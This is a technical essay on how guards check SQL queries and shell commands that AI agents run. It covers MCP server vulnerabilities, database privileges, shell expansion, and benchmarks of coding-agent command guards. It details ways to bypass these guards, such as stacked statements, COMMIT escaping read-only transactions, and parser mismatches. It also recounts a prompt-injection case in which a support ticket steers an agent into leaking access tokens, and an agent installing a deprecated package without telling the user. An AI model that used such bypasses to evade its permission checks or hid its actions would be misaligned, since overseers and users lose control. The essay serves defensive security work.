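ProxySQL is a program that sits between applications and their MySQL databases. Sawicki, who reported a fault in its read-only tool for agents, explains in *CVE-2026-48774* how the tool checked queries. It converted the whole string to upper case, rejected it if it contained any of a fixed list of dangerous substrings, and otherwise accepted it if it began with an allowed keyword such as `SELECT`. It then sent the original string to MySQL over a connection that allowed several statements at once. Sawicki added a statement that renames a table after a harmless `SELECT`. The tool accepted the string because its list did not cover renaming, and MySQL ran both statements. The list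 also missed the commands that lock tables and end other users' connections.

The tool's reply contained only the result of the first statement, so the agent would have had no sign that a table had been renamed. The next query then failed because the results of the second statement were still unread on the connection. An agent investigating that failure would probably look for the cause in the wrong place.

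Sawicki reproduced the fault in versions 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 and says 4.0.9 fixes it. The official record, OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), instead lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.8 as affected and 3.0.9 as the fix. Anyone running ProxySQL with this tool should check their version against both ranges.

Akamai, a security and content-delivery company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found similar checks in two more, those for the analytics databases Apache Pinot and Apache Doris. The Pinot server tested only whether a query began with `SELECT`, and the Doris server examined only the first part of the query. The Doris server also took the database name as a separate argument and put it in front of the query without checking it, so any SQL in that argument became part of the query sent to Doris. A guard for a tool like this has to check the full string the server assembles as well as the agent's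 own query. Apache patched the Doris server in December 2025.

### Lists of forbidden constructs

AWS Labs' open-source MCP server for PostgreSQL searched the whole query for forbidden constructs. This is better than checking only the first word, but the developers have to list every construct that could do harm. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that the list was incomplete, so SQL planted in user-submitted material could change data in read-only mode. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list lacked `set_config`, a function that changes a session's settings from inside an ordinary `SELECT`.

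Five days later, AWS disclosed a worse omission in the same server. PostgreSQL's `COPY` command moves data in and out of tables, and one form of it passes the data to a program on the database's machine. AWS reported in *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) that this form could run operating system commands even in the server's default read-only mode. The fault affected only databases that users ran themselves, and only where the server's account was a superuser or had the privilege to start programs.

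Version 1.1.7 fixed both faults. HOL dates it to 25 June 2026, ten weeks before the first bulletin, so users who updated promptly had the fix before they knew why they needed it. The new version also removes quotation marks from names before it applies its regular expressions. PostgreSQL reads a lower-case function name the same way with or without double quotes, but the old patterns missed the quoted spelling. Cleaning the text also removed the marks of a trailing comment that another check was looking for, so the developers had to run that check on the original text as well. Each of these repairs imitates by hand a small part of PostgreSQL's lexer, which a guard could have used instead.

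AWS Labs' server for MySQL had a related fault, in which comments inside a query could let a forbidden statement pass the check. If these were the special comments that MySQL executes, the fault was a parser differential. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and names the MySQL user's permissions as the effective boundary.

### A parser and an incomplete rule

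Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server from Crystal DBA, lets agents run queries, check a database's health and tune its indexes. Its restricted mode works much as the previous section recommends. It parses each query, checks the parse tree against a list of allowed node types and functions, and runs the query in a read-only transaction.

PostgreSQL allows a function that returns rows to appear in the `FROM` clause, where a table would normally go, and its parser marks this position with a `RangeFunction` node. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that the server did not check function names in these nodes, so it blocked a file-reading function in the usual position but ran the same function in a `FROM` clause. An agent could read any file that the database process could read, including files containing passwords and encryption keys.

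The mistake was in the rule, which accepted a type of node without checking its contents. The parser had produced a correct tree with the function's name in it. A rule that visits every node, like the pseudocode in the previous section, would have found the name, because PostgreSQL's grammar puts the function call just beneath the `RangeFunction` node. Leaving `RangeFunction` off the accepted list would also have worked, but it would have caused false alarms, because analysts often use functions in `FROM` clauses to generate a row for each day of a report.

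OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) lists every version up to 0.3.0 as affected. According to Callahan (2026), in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security*, George Chen reported the fault on 6 June 2026, and a proposed fix was still awaiting review on 5 September. Callahan concludes that parsers and lists of accepted functions cannot replace controls inside the database. The case supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that parsing is no better than matching text. A developer can close this gap by extending an existing check to one more kind of node. The ExecuteAutomation check has no comparable repair, because the first word of a query doesn't determine which functions and statements follow it.

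The read-only transaction was no help here either, because reading a file changes nothing in the database.

### What a read-only transaction forbids

A transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL refuses the commands that ordinarily change the database. Its manual lists them:

- `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `MERGE` and `COPY FROM`, unless they write to a temporary table
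- every `CREATE`, `ALTER` and `DROP` command
- `COMMENT`, `GRANT`, `REVOKE` and `TRUNCATE`
- `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` and `EXECUTE`, if the command they would run is on the list

PostgreSQL enforces this list as it executes each statement, so it doesn't matter how the query is written. It refuses the `WITH` query that empties the shop's sessions table. It also stops `SELECT close_account(user_id) FROM sessions` when the function tries to change an ordinary table, which a guard with only a parser cannot do.

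The list omits anything that does not count as a change to the database. A query in a read-only transaction can still end another user's connection or read a file on the server, if its account has the privilege. It can also copy data out of tables with `COPY TO`, including the form that starts a program. A read-only transaction would therefore not have stopped the second AWS fault. Glama's *postgres mcp*, which describes another PostgreSQL server for agents, likewise warns that read-only mode limits database writes but not every side effect.

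### One statement at a time

The PostgreSQL reference server, which Anthropic published in November 2024 as an example of how to build an MCP server, relied entirely on read-only transactions to prevent writes. For each call, it opened a transaction, sent the agent's text to PostgreSQL and rolled the transaction back. It never inspected the text, so it did not depend on a list of forbidden words that could be incomplete. But the text could contain several statements, including the command that ends a transaction. PostgreSQL then ran any remaining statements outside the read-only transaction, with all the rights of the account. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a demonstration that deleted every table this way. The server's rollback could not undo the deletion because the transaction had already ended.

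An agent could do this by accident, because maintenance scripts often end each step with `COMMIT`. If an agent copies a script that counts the old rows and then deletes them, the `COMMIT` after the count ends the read-only transaction, and the deletion succeeds.

The remedy depends on how a client sends text to PostgreSQL. In the simple query protocol, the client sends the text in one message, and PostgreSQL runs every statement in it. In the extended query protocol, the client sends the text in a Parse message, any values in a Bind message, and then an Execute message. PostgreSQL rejects a Parse message that contains more than one statement. According to the manual, this is because allowing several commands in a prepared statement, which is what Parse creates, would complicate the protocol too much. Although the reason isn't security, the restriction is very useful to a guard because PostgreSQL's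 own parser counts the statements.

Datadog's patch gave the query a name, which makes the driver use the extended protocol. The server Glama describes sends all its queries this way. For MySQL, Sawicki recommends turning off the connection option that permits several statements in one query.

The patch also made the server close the database connection after each call. The old server kept its connections open and shared them between callers. Datadog Security Labs showed that a caller who had left the transaction could set the query time limit to one millisecond, which would make other people's queries on that connection fail. Using an account with few privileges doesn't prevent this, because PostgreSQL lets any user change that setting.

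Very few users received the fix through a normal package update. A researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the first release, and Datadog reported it again, with the patch, on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released a fixed package on 9 April, the same day Datadog submitted the patch. Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the project on 29 May, but the package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, remained unpatched. In August 2025, users were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

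Agents may be keeping Anthropic's archived servers in use. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on a Glow Labs study of coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested one of these servers. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have recalled the package's name from its training data. One agent looked up the package it had chosen, received the notice "This package is deprecated", and installed it anyway without telling the user. Glow Labs looked only at sessions with an outdated server, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often agents choose one.

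### Privileges in the database

AWS recommends the same workaround for both faults in its PostgreSQL server, which is to connect through a dedicated role that has only the privileges it needs. AWS calls this the strongest control. A role is PostgreSQL's term for an account or a group of accounts. For an agent that only reads, AWS advises granting the rights to connect, to use the necessary schemas and to run `SELECT` on what they contain. An agent that writes should get only the specific rights it needs, such as `DELETE` on one table. It should never connect as a superuser, because superusers can read stored credentials and end other people's sessions.

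These privileges work well because the database checks them after it has parsed the query and matched the names to tables. No second parser is involved that could interpret the query differently, and the dialect, quotation marks and search path make no difference. The approach also fails closed. According to *Best practices for AI agents*, in the documentation of the PostgreSQL hosting company Tiger Data, a newly created read-only role can log in but cannot read any table until someone grants it access.

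A database role with suitably limited privileges would have contained most of the faults above. MySQL would have blocked the table rename, and PostgreSQL would have blocked attempts to read files or start programs. AWS also suggests making transactions read-only at the role level. This helps protect against mistakes, but a PostgreSQL session can change this default, so limiting the role's privileges matters more.

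Roles can be quite precise. PostgreSQL can grant `SELECT` on individual columns, which is the kind of rule that *GRID* could not enforce while a model was still writing the query. It can also restrict a role to certain rows through row-level security. The shop in the previous section wanted its agent to delete expired sessions and no others, and could write that policy directly:

```
CREATE POLICY agent_cleanup ON sessions
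    FOR DELETE TO agent
    USING (expires_at < now());
```

The shop also has to enable row-level security for the table, grant the agent's role `SELECT` and `DELETE`, and add a policy that lets the role read every row. PostgreSQL then combines the delete policy's condition with the condition in each `DELETE`. The query with the stray `OR` now deletes the 1,200 expired sessions and leaves the other 38,800 alone. The agent can also write the condition as `now() > expires_at`, which caused a false alarm under the tree rule.

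A database role cannot enforce some of the other rules the shop wants. PostgreSQL has no privilege to delete "up to 2,000 rows", and it either runs a statement or returns an error, with no option to ask a person first. The shop can partly work around this with two accounts, one for reading and one for writing, if the software around the agent uses the writing account only after a person has approved the query. That person still needs a good description of what the query will do.

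Indirect effects are another gap. The clean-up still cascades to the saved carts even if the agent's role has no right to delete them, because PostgreSQL carries out a cascade with the rights of the table's owner. Functions can also get around the role's limits. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function, and the function's author can make it run with its owner's privileges. An agent with only read permission could then close accounts by calling `close_account`, unless a read-only transaction stops it.

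A role also does not restrict what an agent does with the data it has read. *6th July 2025* (Willison, 2025) discusses an attack scenario that the security company General Analysis devised for the MCP server of the database host Supabase. A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a table of access tokens and post the table's contents in the same ticket, where the attacker can see them. The agent's account bypasses row-level security, so the database allows both steps.

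A read-only role would block the post, but if the role could still read the tokens, the agent could send them out through another tool, such as a web request. The shop can withhold the token table from the role, but support staff need the agent to read the tickets, which contain customers' names and complaints. The database cannot distinguish reading a ticket to answer a colleague from reading it to pass it to a stranger, because the query and the account are the same in both cases.

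## Shell commands: how a string becomes running programs

A database's privileges can stop a query that a guard misread, but a command shell gives less protection. It starts programs with the rights of the person running the agent, who can usually delete every file in their home directory. More therefore depends on how well the guard interprets a command before it runs, and the shell rewrites commands heavily before starting any program.

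### From text to argument list

The POSIX standard, which most Unix-like systems follow, fixes the order in which a shell works. According to The Open Group (2024), which publishes the standard, the shell breaks its input into tokens and parses them into commands. It then expands each word, for example by replacing a variable with its value, opens any files the command uses for input or output, and finally starts the program. GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page in the manual for Bash, the usual Linux shell, describes the same sequence.

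Suppose an agent is tidying the online shop's project directory. An earlier command stored the name `old logs` in a variable called `dir`, and the directory of that name contains two files, `feb.log` and `jan.log`. The agent now sends this command:

```
rm -v "$dir"/*.log > removed.txt && rmdir "$dir"
```

The first half deletes the log files and writes their names to `removed.txt`. In the second half, `rmdir` removes the directory only if it is empty. The `&&` makes the shell run the second half only if the first succeeds. The table shows how the first half goes from text to running program.

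| Step | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | `rm`, `-v`, `"$dir"/*.log`, `>`, `removed.txt`, `&&`, `rmdir`, `"$dir"` | The text and any aliases |
| Parsing | Two simple commands joined by `&&`, the first with a redirection | The tokens and the shell's grammar |
| Variables and substitutions | `"old logs"/*.log` | The value of `dir` |
| Field splitting | No change, because the variable is in quotation marks | A variable called `IFS` |
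| Filename expansion | `"old logs"/feb.log` and `"old logs"/jan.log` | The files in the directory at that moment |
| Quote removal | `old logs/feb.log` and `old logs/jan.log` | Nothing new |
| Redirection | A new or emptied `removed.txt` | The current directory and the shell's settings |
| Launch | `rm`, running with three arguments | The shell's functions and the directories it searches for programs |

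A guard can work out the first two rows from the text if it uses the same grammar as the shell. Aliases, which are short names that users define for longer pieces of text, are the one complication. The shell substitutes them while it is still forming tokens, so an alias can change the tree. Bash ignores aliases by default when it isn't running interactively. The other rows depend on the environment, the filesystem or the state of the shell, so the guard can determine the tree beforehand but not the final words.

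Expansion does not change the tree. The shell finds the operators before it inserts the value of `dir`, so a semicolon or `&&` inside the value is ordinary text. In this respect, a shell variable is safer than user input pasted into a SQL query. The exception is `eval`, a built-in command that joins its arguments into a string, which the shell then parses as a new command.

When a command redirects its output with `>`, the shell empties the target file before the program starts. An agent that tried to sort a file in place with `sort orders.csv > orders.csv` would therefore erase its contents. A guard that checks only command names would allow this, because `sort` ordinarily just reads. In the parse tree, the redirection is a separate node with `orders.csv` as its target.

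### Quotation marks and empty variables

The shell splits the value of an unquoted variable into separate words, by default at spaces, tabs and newlines. It splits only text that came from an expansion. Suppose the project also has a directory called `logs`, which contains the shop's live log, `oct.log`. The next table shows the arguments that `rm` receives after `-v`, assuming there are no log files in the top directory of the filesystem.

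| Written as | If `dir` is `old logs` | If `dir` is empty |
|---|---|---|
| `"$dir"/*.log` | `old logs/feb.log`, `old logs/jan.log` | `/*.log` |
| `$dir/*.log` | `old`, `logs/oct.log` | `/*.log` |
| `"$dir/*.log"` | `old logs/*.log` | `/*.log` |

Without quotation marks, `rm` reports that there is no file called `old` and then deletes the live log. Because one of the two deletions failed, `rm` returns an error and the shell skips `rmdir`. The agent sees only the error about `old`, since the list of deleted files went to `removed.txt`, and it may well conclude that the command did nothing. In the last spelling, the quotation marks also cover the wildcard, so `rm` looks for a file literally named `*.log` and deletes nothing.

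A rule that matches the prefix `rm -v` treats all three spellings alike. A parse tree records which parts of a word are in quotation marks, so a guard can escalate any deletion that contains an unquoted variable.

Quotation marks make no difference when `dir` is empty, because the path then starts at the top of the filesystem. This command does no harm there, because a POSIX shell leaves a wildcard pattern unchanged if nothing matches it, and `rm` then reports that no file named `/*.log` exists. But in `rm -r "$dir"/*`, the shell would expand the pattern into a list of every top-level directory. GNU `rm` refuses to delete `/` recursively, but that protection doesn't apply here because the shell has already replaced `/*` with the individual directories. File permissions would protect most of the system from an ordinary user, but not that user's own files.

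An agent can easily end up with an empty variable. Some agent software starts a new shell for every command, so a variable set in one tool call no longer exists in the next.

People make such mistakes too. In *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, Greenberg and Blatt (2019) cite a script for the games platform Steam that wiped hard drives because of a misunderstanding of expansion. They call it a famous example among many similar bugs, in which expansion gives a command too many or too few arguments.

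The shell language includes a safeguard against empty variables. If the agent writes `"${dir:?}"/*.log`, the shell reports an error instead of starting `rm` when `dir` is unset or empty. A guard with a parser can require this form in every deletion and send commands that lack it back to the agent for rewriting. The shell option `set -u` is weaker because it catches unset variables but not empty ones. Neither helps if `dir` is set to the wrong directory.

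When an unquoted variable is empty and forms a whole word, the shell drops that word from the argument list. For example, an agent might run `find $dir -name '*.log' -delete` to delete the logs beneath a directory. If `dir` is empty, GNU `find` receives no starting directory, so it deletes every log file beneath the current one. If the variable were quoted, as `"$dir"`, `find` would receive an empty name and report an error.

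A missing pair of quotation marks can do even more damage with a tilde. At the start of a word, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory. Programs that don't expand it sometimes create a directory named `~`, for instance when a settings file contains the path `~/cache`. An agent that notices this stray directory and runs `rm -r ~` will delete the user's home directory instead. The command that deletes the stray directory is `rm -r './~'`. A guard can tell the two commands apart from the text alone, because the parse tree shows whether the tilde is unquoted.

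### Why a guard cannot simply expand the command first

A guard can't always safely carry out the expansions itself and check the final words, because expansion can run programs. A word may contain a command substitution, such as the `$(rm -v notes.txt)` in the earlier `echo` example. The command `rm $(cat stale.txt)` deletes the files listed in `stale.txt`. A parser finds both `rm` and `cat` in the tree, but the file names come from the output of `cat`. The guard could run `cat` to preview them without doing harm, but previewing a substitution that starts a build or sends a request would actually start the build or send the request.

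The shell runs some command substitutions only under certain conditions. In `${x:-$(ls)}`, an example from The Open Group, it runs `ls` only if `x` is unset or empty. Other expansions assign a new value to a variable, so previewing them in the agent's own shell could change what the real command does.

Chained commands add a timing problem, because the shell expands the second command only when it is about to run it. If an agent runs `unzip -o backup.zip && rm *.tmp`, the wildcard may match files that exist only after the archive has been unpacked, so listing the current directory beforehand would not show them.

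The second command may also run in the wrong directory. An agent trying to empty the `build` directory might write `cd build; rm -r *`. If `build` doesn't exist, `cd` fails, but the semicolon lets the shell continue, and `rm` deletes the contents of the current directory. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, the shell would not run `rm`. A parser identifies the operator, so a guard can reject any deletion that follows a `cd` and a semicolon, without knowing whether `build` exists.

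When a payload has several lines, even the parse tree may depend on the effects of earlier commands. The shell runs each complete command before it splits the next into tokens, so an alias defined on one line can change how a shell with aliases enabled parses a later line.

### How much a shell has to know

Greenberg and Blatt measured this dependence in an unusually direct way, by writing out the meaning of the whole POSIX shell language as formal rules. In outline, each rule takes a state and a command, performs one small step and gives a new state and whatever remains of the command:

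`state, command → new state, remaining command`

The rules are executable, so the result, called Smoosh, also works as an ordinary shell. It passed all 418 of the official POSIX tests that do not depend on language and regional settings. Bash failed 4 of them, dash 20 and mksh 35.

Much of the state in these rules affects the short cleanup command. The shell needs its environment variables to find the value of `dir`, and its aliases and functions to resolve `rm`. The current directory determines where `removed.txt` goes, and the result of the first command determines whether `rmdir` runs. One shell option turns off wildcards, and another stops `>` from overwriting an existing file. Smoosh needs 40 operations from outside the shell language to carry out the rules, and 24 of them concern the filesystem.

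Greenberg and Blatt also built a tool that steps through a command in a simulated system and displays each expansion. Given a description of the variables and directories, it could show which files the wildcard in the cleanup command matches. But its simulated filesystem stores only file names, not contents, so the tool can't redirect output to a file or run a program such as `rm`. They suggest a version that reads the real filesystem and ignores every write. A guard could use that version to preview many single commands, but chained commands would still mislead it. In the `unzip` example, the simulated `unzip` would create no files, so the wildcard would match nothing to delete.

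Shells also differ in how they interpret the same command. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant places where the standard calls behaviour "unspecified", which leaves it to whoever writes the shell. Some differences affect everyday commands. zsh, the default shell on Macs, does not split unquoted variables unless the user turns splitting on, so `rm -v $dir/*.log` deletes the two old logs in zsh and the live log in Bash.

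Smoosh parses shell commands with libdash, a library built from the parser of dash, which Debian and Ubuntu use as their basic shell. A guard could use libdash to parse dash commands, just as one can use libpg_query to parse PostgreSQL queries, but libdash would misread some Bash. In Bash, `[[ $a > $b ]]` compares two strings. dash lacks this construct and treats the same text as a command whose output goes into a file. That mistake would only cause a false alarm, but others could make the guard miss a write.

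### Parsing faults in Claude Code

Claude Code parses shell commands to decide which ones may run without the user's approval. The table lists eight faults in its checks that public databases recorded between August 2025 and February 2026.

| Made public | What the check misjudged | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | A command involving `echo` | 1.0.20 |
| 10 September 2025 | A command involving `rg`, a search program | 1.0.105 |
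| 21 November 2025 | A command for `sed`, a text-editing program | 2.0.31 |
| 3 December 2025 | The `IFS` variable and one-letter options | 1.0.93 |
| 3 February 2026 | A command for `find` | 2.0.72 |
| 3 February 2026 | A form of redirection in zsh | 2.0.74 |
| 6 February 2026 | `sed` and `echo` joined by a pipe | 2.0.55 |
| 6 February 2026 | A change of directory combined with a write | 2.0.57 |

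The first six entries give parsing as the cause, while the last two refer more broadly to validation. The fix in version 2.0.74 came last. Entries were often published well after the fix. For example, the fix for the fault published in December 2025 was already in version 1.0.93, which was released before the version that fixed the fault published in September.

The two oldest entries, GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* and *CVE-2025-58764* (both 2025), report only that an error in command parsing let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) is more specific and mentions `IFS`, the variable that sets which characters the shell splits values at. A check that always splits at spaces can produce different words from the shell's.

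The zsh flaw was a mismatch between shell dialects. NVD's *CVE-2026-24053 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an error in how a Bash command validator parsed zsh's "clobber" syntax, which forces output over an existing file. For zsh users, the error could allow writes outside the working directory without a prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) also limits the flaw to zsh users.

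A guard that parses the shell language correctly can still miss what `sed` and `find` will do, because both programs have small languages of their own. A `sed` script can write to files, and `find` can delete files or start other programs. The shell treats these instructions as arguments, so a guard that accepts some uses of `find` and refuses others has to parse the arguments as `find` does. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an error in parsing `sed` commands allowed writes to arbitrary files despite a check meant to allow only read-only commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) reports that untrusted commands could run through `find`.

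The remaining two faults involved combinations of commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes how piped `sed` and `echo` commands could write to protected directories, but only if the user had turned on automatic acceptance of edits. OSV's *CVE-2026-25722* (2026) describes a check that did not properly account for a directory change before a write. A relative path points to a different file after a `cd`, so a guard that judges each command separately can approve a write to the wrong place.

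These entries describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, and most credit an outside researcher. According to five of them, exploiting the fault, or doing so reliably, required getting untrusted content into the model's context, as in prompt injection. The entries are not evidence that an agent triggered any of these faults by accident. They also can't show how often the checks fail, because advisories don't cover commands that a guard judged correctly. As with SQL dialects, failing closed does not help when the guard's parser accepts a command but misreads it.

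### What a parser can settle in advance

Whether a guard can decide from the parse tree depends on both the rule and the command. The table is for cases where the guard parses for the shell that will run the command, and the software around the agent controls aliases, functions and the directories the shell searches for programs.

| Rule | A parser can decide if | Escalate if |
|---|---|---|
| Run only listed programs | Every command name, at every depth, is a literal word | A name comes from a variable or substitution, or the program runs further code, as `eval`, `sh` and `make` do |
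| Write output only to listed files | Every redirection has a literal target, and the programs have no other way to write | A target contains an expansion, or a program such as `sed` can write files itself |
| Delete only inside `build` | Each target starts with the literal text `build/`, has no `..` in it, and no `cd` comes first | A variable, substitution or earlier `cd` determines the location |
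| Delete at most 20 files | Each target is a literal file name and the command cannot delete directories | A wildcard, a variable or a recursive option determines the number |
| Use `:?` and quotation marks for every variable in a deletion | Always, for deletions written out in the command | The deletion is in a script or another program |

A guard can sometimes judge a command that contains a wildcard without knowing which files it will match. In POSIX, `*` never matches a slash, so everything that `build/*` matches is directly inside `build`. The guard can therefore apply a rule about the files' location, but not one about their number. It still has to check whether `build` is a link to another directory, which requires access to the filesystem.

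The literal prefix also prevents a program from treating a filename as an option. If the current directory contains a file named `-r`, the wildcard in `rm *` adds `-r` to the argument list, and `rm` interprets it as the option to delete directories. Quoting the filename would not help even if the agent had typed it, because the shell removes the quotation marks before `rm` starts. With `rm build/*`, every argument from the wildcard starts with `build/`, so none can look like an option.

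A variable can add options to a command that normally only reads. In `sort $opts names.csv`, for example, `$opts` could contain `-o`, the option that makes `sort` write its output to a file. A guard that allows `sort` without approval should therefore escalate when the command's arguments include an unquoted variable, or look up the variable's value in the shell that will run the command.

When a guard escalates a command, the person deciding may not know the value of `$dir` either. If the words contain only variables and wildcards, with no substitutions or assignments, the guard can safely expand them in the agent's shell and show the result alongside the command. For the unquoted cleanup, the person would see `old` and `logs/oct.log` and could recognise the live log. The guard should expand the words again just before the command runs, and ask again if the result has changed.

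## What tests of shell guards have measured

Coding agents come with guards that check shell commands before the commands run. Some guards compare the first words of a command with a list, while others build a parse tree and apply rules to every command in it. In 2026, researchers measured how often such guards are wrong and what causes the mistakes.

### How vendors write command rules

The simplest design is a list of allowed and denied prefixes. Roo Code, an open-source coding agent, splits a command into tokens and compares its beginning with such a list, according to Li.

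Claude Code's rules are patterns with wildcards, and Anthropic has built a good deal of parsing around them. In the rule `git log *`, the asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so the rule covers every `git log` command. Claude Code splits a command at line breaks and at operators such as `&&` and `|`, and runs it without a prompt only if every part is allowed. A deny rule applies if any part matches, even one inside a command substitution. Claude Code also strips certain wrappers before matching, so a rule for `npm test *` covers `timeout 30 npm test`, where `timeout` stops the tests if they run longer than 30 seconds. It does not strip programs that start commands in a separate development environment, so a rule that allows anything after `devbox run` also allows a command that deletes files.

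Some of Claude Code's checks are specific to one program. For example, a prefix rule for `find` cannot approve a `find` command that deletes files or starts other programs. Claude Code also checks the target of redirected output against the rules for editing files, so permission to run `git commit` does not include permission to write its output to a file.

In its documentation, Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". A rule against `git push` does not match a push with an option between the two words. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox for restrictions that do not depend on how a command is written.

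Codex matches tokens instead of text. OpenAI's *Rules* gives the example of a rule with the elements `gh`, `pr` and `view`, which covers commands for viewing a proposed change on GitHub. The rule does not match if an option comes before `view`. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats all of it as a single argument to the shell. An allow rule for one program in the script then cannot approve the whole script, but a rule that forbids a program cannot match inside it either. Codex uses its other settings to decide whether to run the script.

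OpenAI labels these rules experimental and advises users to review any prefix that Codex suggests before accepting it. An allow rule in Codex skips the prompt and also lets the command run outside the sandbox. OpenAI presents rules as a way to make specific exceptions to the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how its own engineers use them to let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval.

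Lists of forbidden commands are hard to complete. In the preprint *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub, had a language model propose other commands with the same effects as the forbidden ones, and tested these in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists, depending on the kind of file operation, did not fully block what they were meant to block.

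### Eight guards compared with Bash

*ParseGap*, also a preprint, compares the verdicts of eight coding agents' guards with what the commands do when run. Li gave each command to the vendor's unmodified guard and separately ran it in Bash 5.2, inside a container with no network. Monitors recorded which programs started and which files changed. The main policy was read-only and permitted 18 inspection programs, such as `ls`, `grep` and `sort`, along with some Git commands and restricted forms of `find` and `sed`.

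A command counted as a false allow only if the guard permitted it and it then did something the policy forbids. Test sets of attacks usually include some that do nothing, and a guard's verdicts on those should not affect its score.

Li attributes most false allows to one or more of three boundaries:

- At the parse boundary, the guard and Bash divide the text into different commands or words, which is a parser differential.
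- At the utility boundary, they agree on the commands, but an argument, a redirection or a variable set in front of the program causes an effect that the policy forbids.
- At the confinement boundary, the guard's approval switches off a sandbox that would have prevented the effect.

The table gives results under the read-only policy. The attack commands come from templates designed to get past a guard. The 55 inspection cases use only permitted programs, but in ways that write files or start other programs. The last two columns cover ordinary commands, some of which only read and some of which do more than read.

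| Agent | How its guard reads commands | Attack commands allowed (of 968) | Inspection cases allowed (of 55) | Read-only commands escalated (of 161) | Other ordinary commands allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Regular expressions and tokens | 42.7% | 44 | 0 | 219 |
| Roo Code | Tokens, after some rewriting | 45.9% | 41 | 4 | 12 |
| Continue | Hand-written parser | 2.5% | 9 | 18 | 18 |
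| Qwen Code | tree-sitter parser | 43.3% | 47 | 3 | 53 |
| OpenCode | tree-sitter parser | 9.3% | 41 | 4 | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | tree-sitter parser | 4.2% | 41 | 6 | 39 |
| Mistral Vibe | tree-sitter parser and checks for 15 programs | 0.9% | 20 | 28 | 2 |
| Codex | tree-sitter parser, plain commands only | 2.1% | 39 | 37 | 2 |

Cline's last two figures come from a check that could not use the same list of permitted programs, so they are not comparable with the rest.

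The guards that build a parse tree did far better on the attack commands than the two that work with tokens or regular expressions, except for Qwen Code's guard. It correctly detected commands nested inside other commands and returned "ask", but a later step let the user's allow rule for the outer program override that result. Li attributes the guard's high failure rate to the order in which it applied its rules.

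The parsers had faults too. Tree-sitter is a parsing library made for code editors, which need a syntax tree quickly, even from half-written code. Li found that its Bash grammar can parse two commands on separate lines as one command with a long argument. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use this grammar, so neither guard applied its deny rules to the second command. In an editor, the same mistake would probably do no more than give a word the wrong colour. Li reported the new faults to the vendors and the grammar's maintainers on 22 November 2026 and withheld the exact text that triggers the unpatched ones.

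The type of parser explains much less about the results on ordinary commands. Roo Code, which has no parse tree, wrongly allowed 12 of the 316, and three of the guards that use tree-sitter wrongly allowed more. Mistral Vibe and Codex wrongly allowed only two each, but they escalated roughly a fifth of the harmless read-only commands, whereas most of the others escalated less than 4%. Some of this escalation is deliberate, since Codex is designed to interpret only plain commands. The results also differ because Roo Code, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code did not guard output redirections. A parser finds these easily, but a rule must then check them.

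The percentages describe Li's test sets, not the commands agents usually write. Li chose those sets and designed ShellPlan, a competing guard in the same preprint. The comparison leaves out closed-source tools whose terms prohibit automated benchmarks, and Claude Code is not among the eight.

### When the parse is right and the verdict is wrong

All eight guards allowed some of the 55 inspection cases, from 9 for Continue to 47 for Qwen Code. None of these cases requires the guard to parse the command differently from the shell.

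The program `sort` shows why. Developers put it on lists of harmless programs because it normally only prints the sorted lines, but its documented `-o` option saves them to a file. An agent has good reason to use this option to sort a file in place, because `sort -o orders.csv orders.csv` reads everything before it replaces the contents, unlike the redirection that erased `orders.csv` in the previous section.

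As with `find` and `sed`, a correct parse of the shell command does not show what the arguments do. In `grep`, `-o` prints only the matching text and changes no files. A guard therefore needs a separate description of each program's options. GNU programs make this harder because they accept long names for many options, abbreviations of those names, and several one-letter options run together.

Li describes three ways in which inspection programs exceeded the read-only policy. Some programs, such as `sort`, accept an argument that names an output file. Others have options that start a second program, for example to convert a file before searching it. Still others read environment variables, which a command can set just before the program's name. Of the 55 cases, 18 started another program, and Qwen Code's guard allowed 12 of those.

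Checks written for individual programs help, but they can easily miss cases. Mistral Vibe had such checks for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the 55 cases, while most of the other guards allowed about twice as many. A list of dangerous options has the same weakness as the lists of forbidden SQL constructs.

Li also tested whether the faults survive in complete products by asking two recent models to run test commands in the agents themselves. With restrictive rules in place, a forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with one model and 24 of 33 with the other. In most of the second model's remaining trials, it declined to run anything. A vendor's guard stopped the command as Li had written it in only one test case, in which Qwen Code recognised the output option of `sort` as a file edit and applied its rules for edits. This happened with both models. The prompts asked for the commands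 directly, so these trials confirm that the faults have real effects but do not measure how often an agent would cause them unprompted.

### Approval that removes the sandbox

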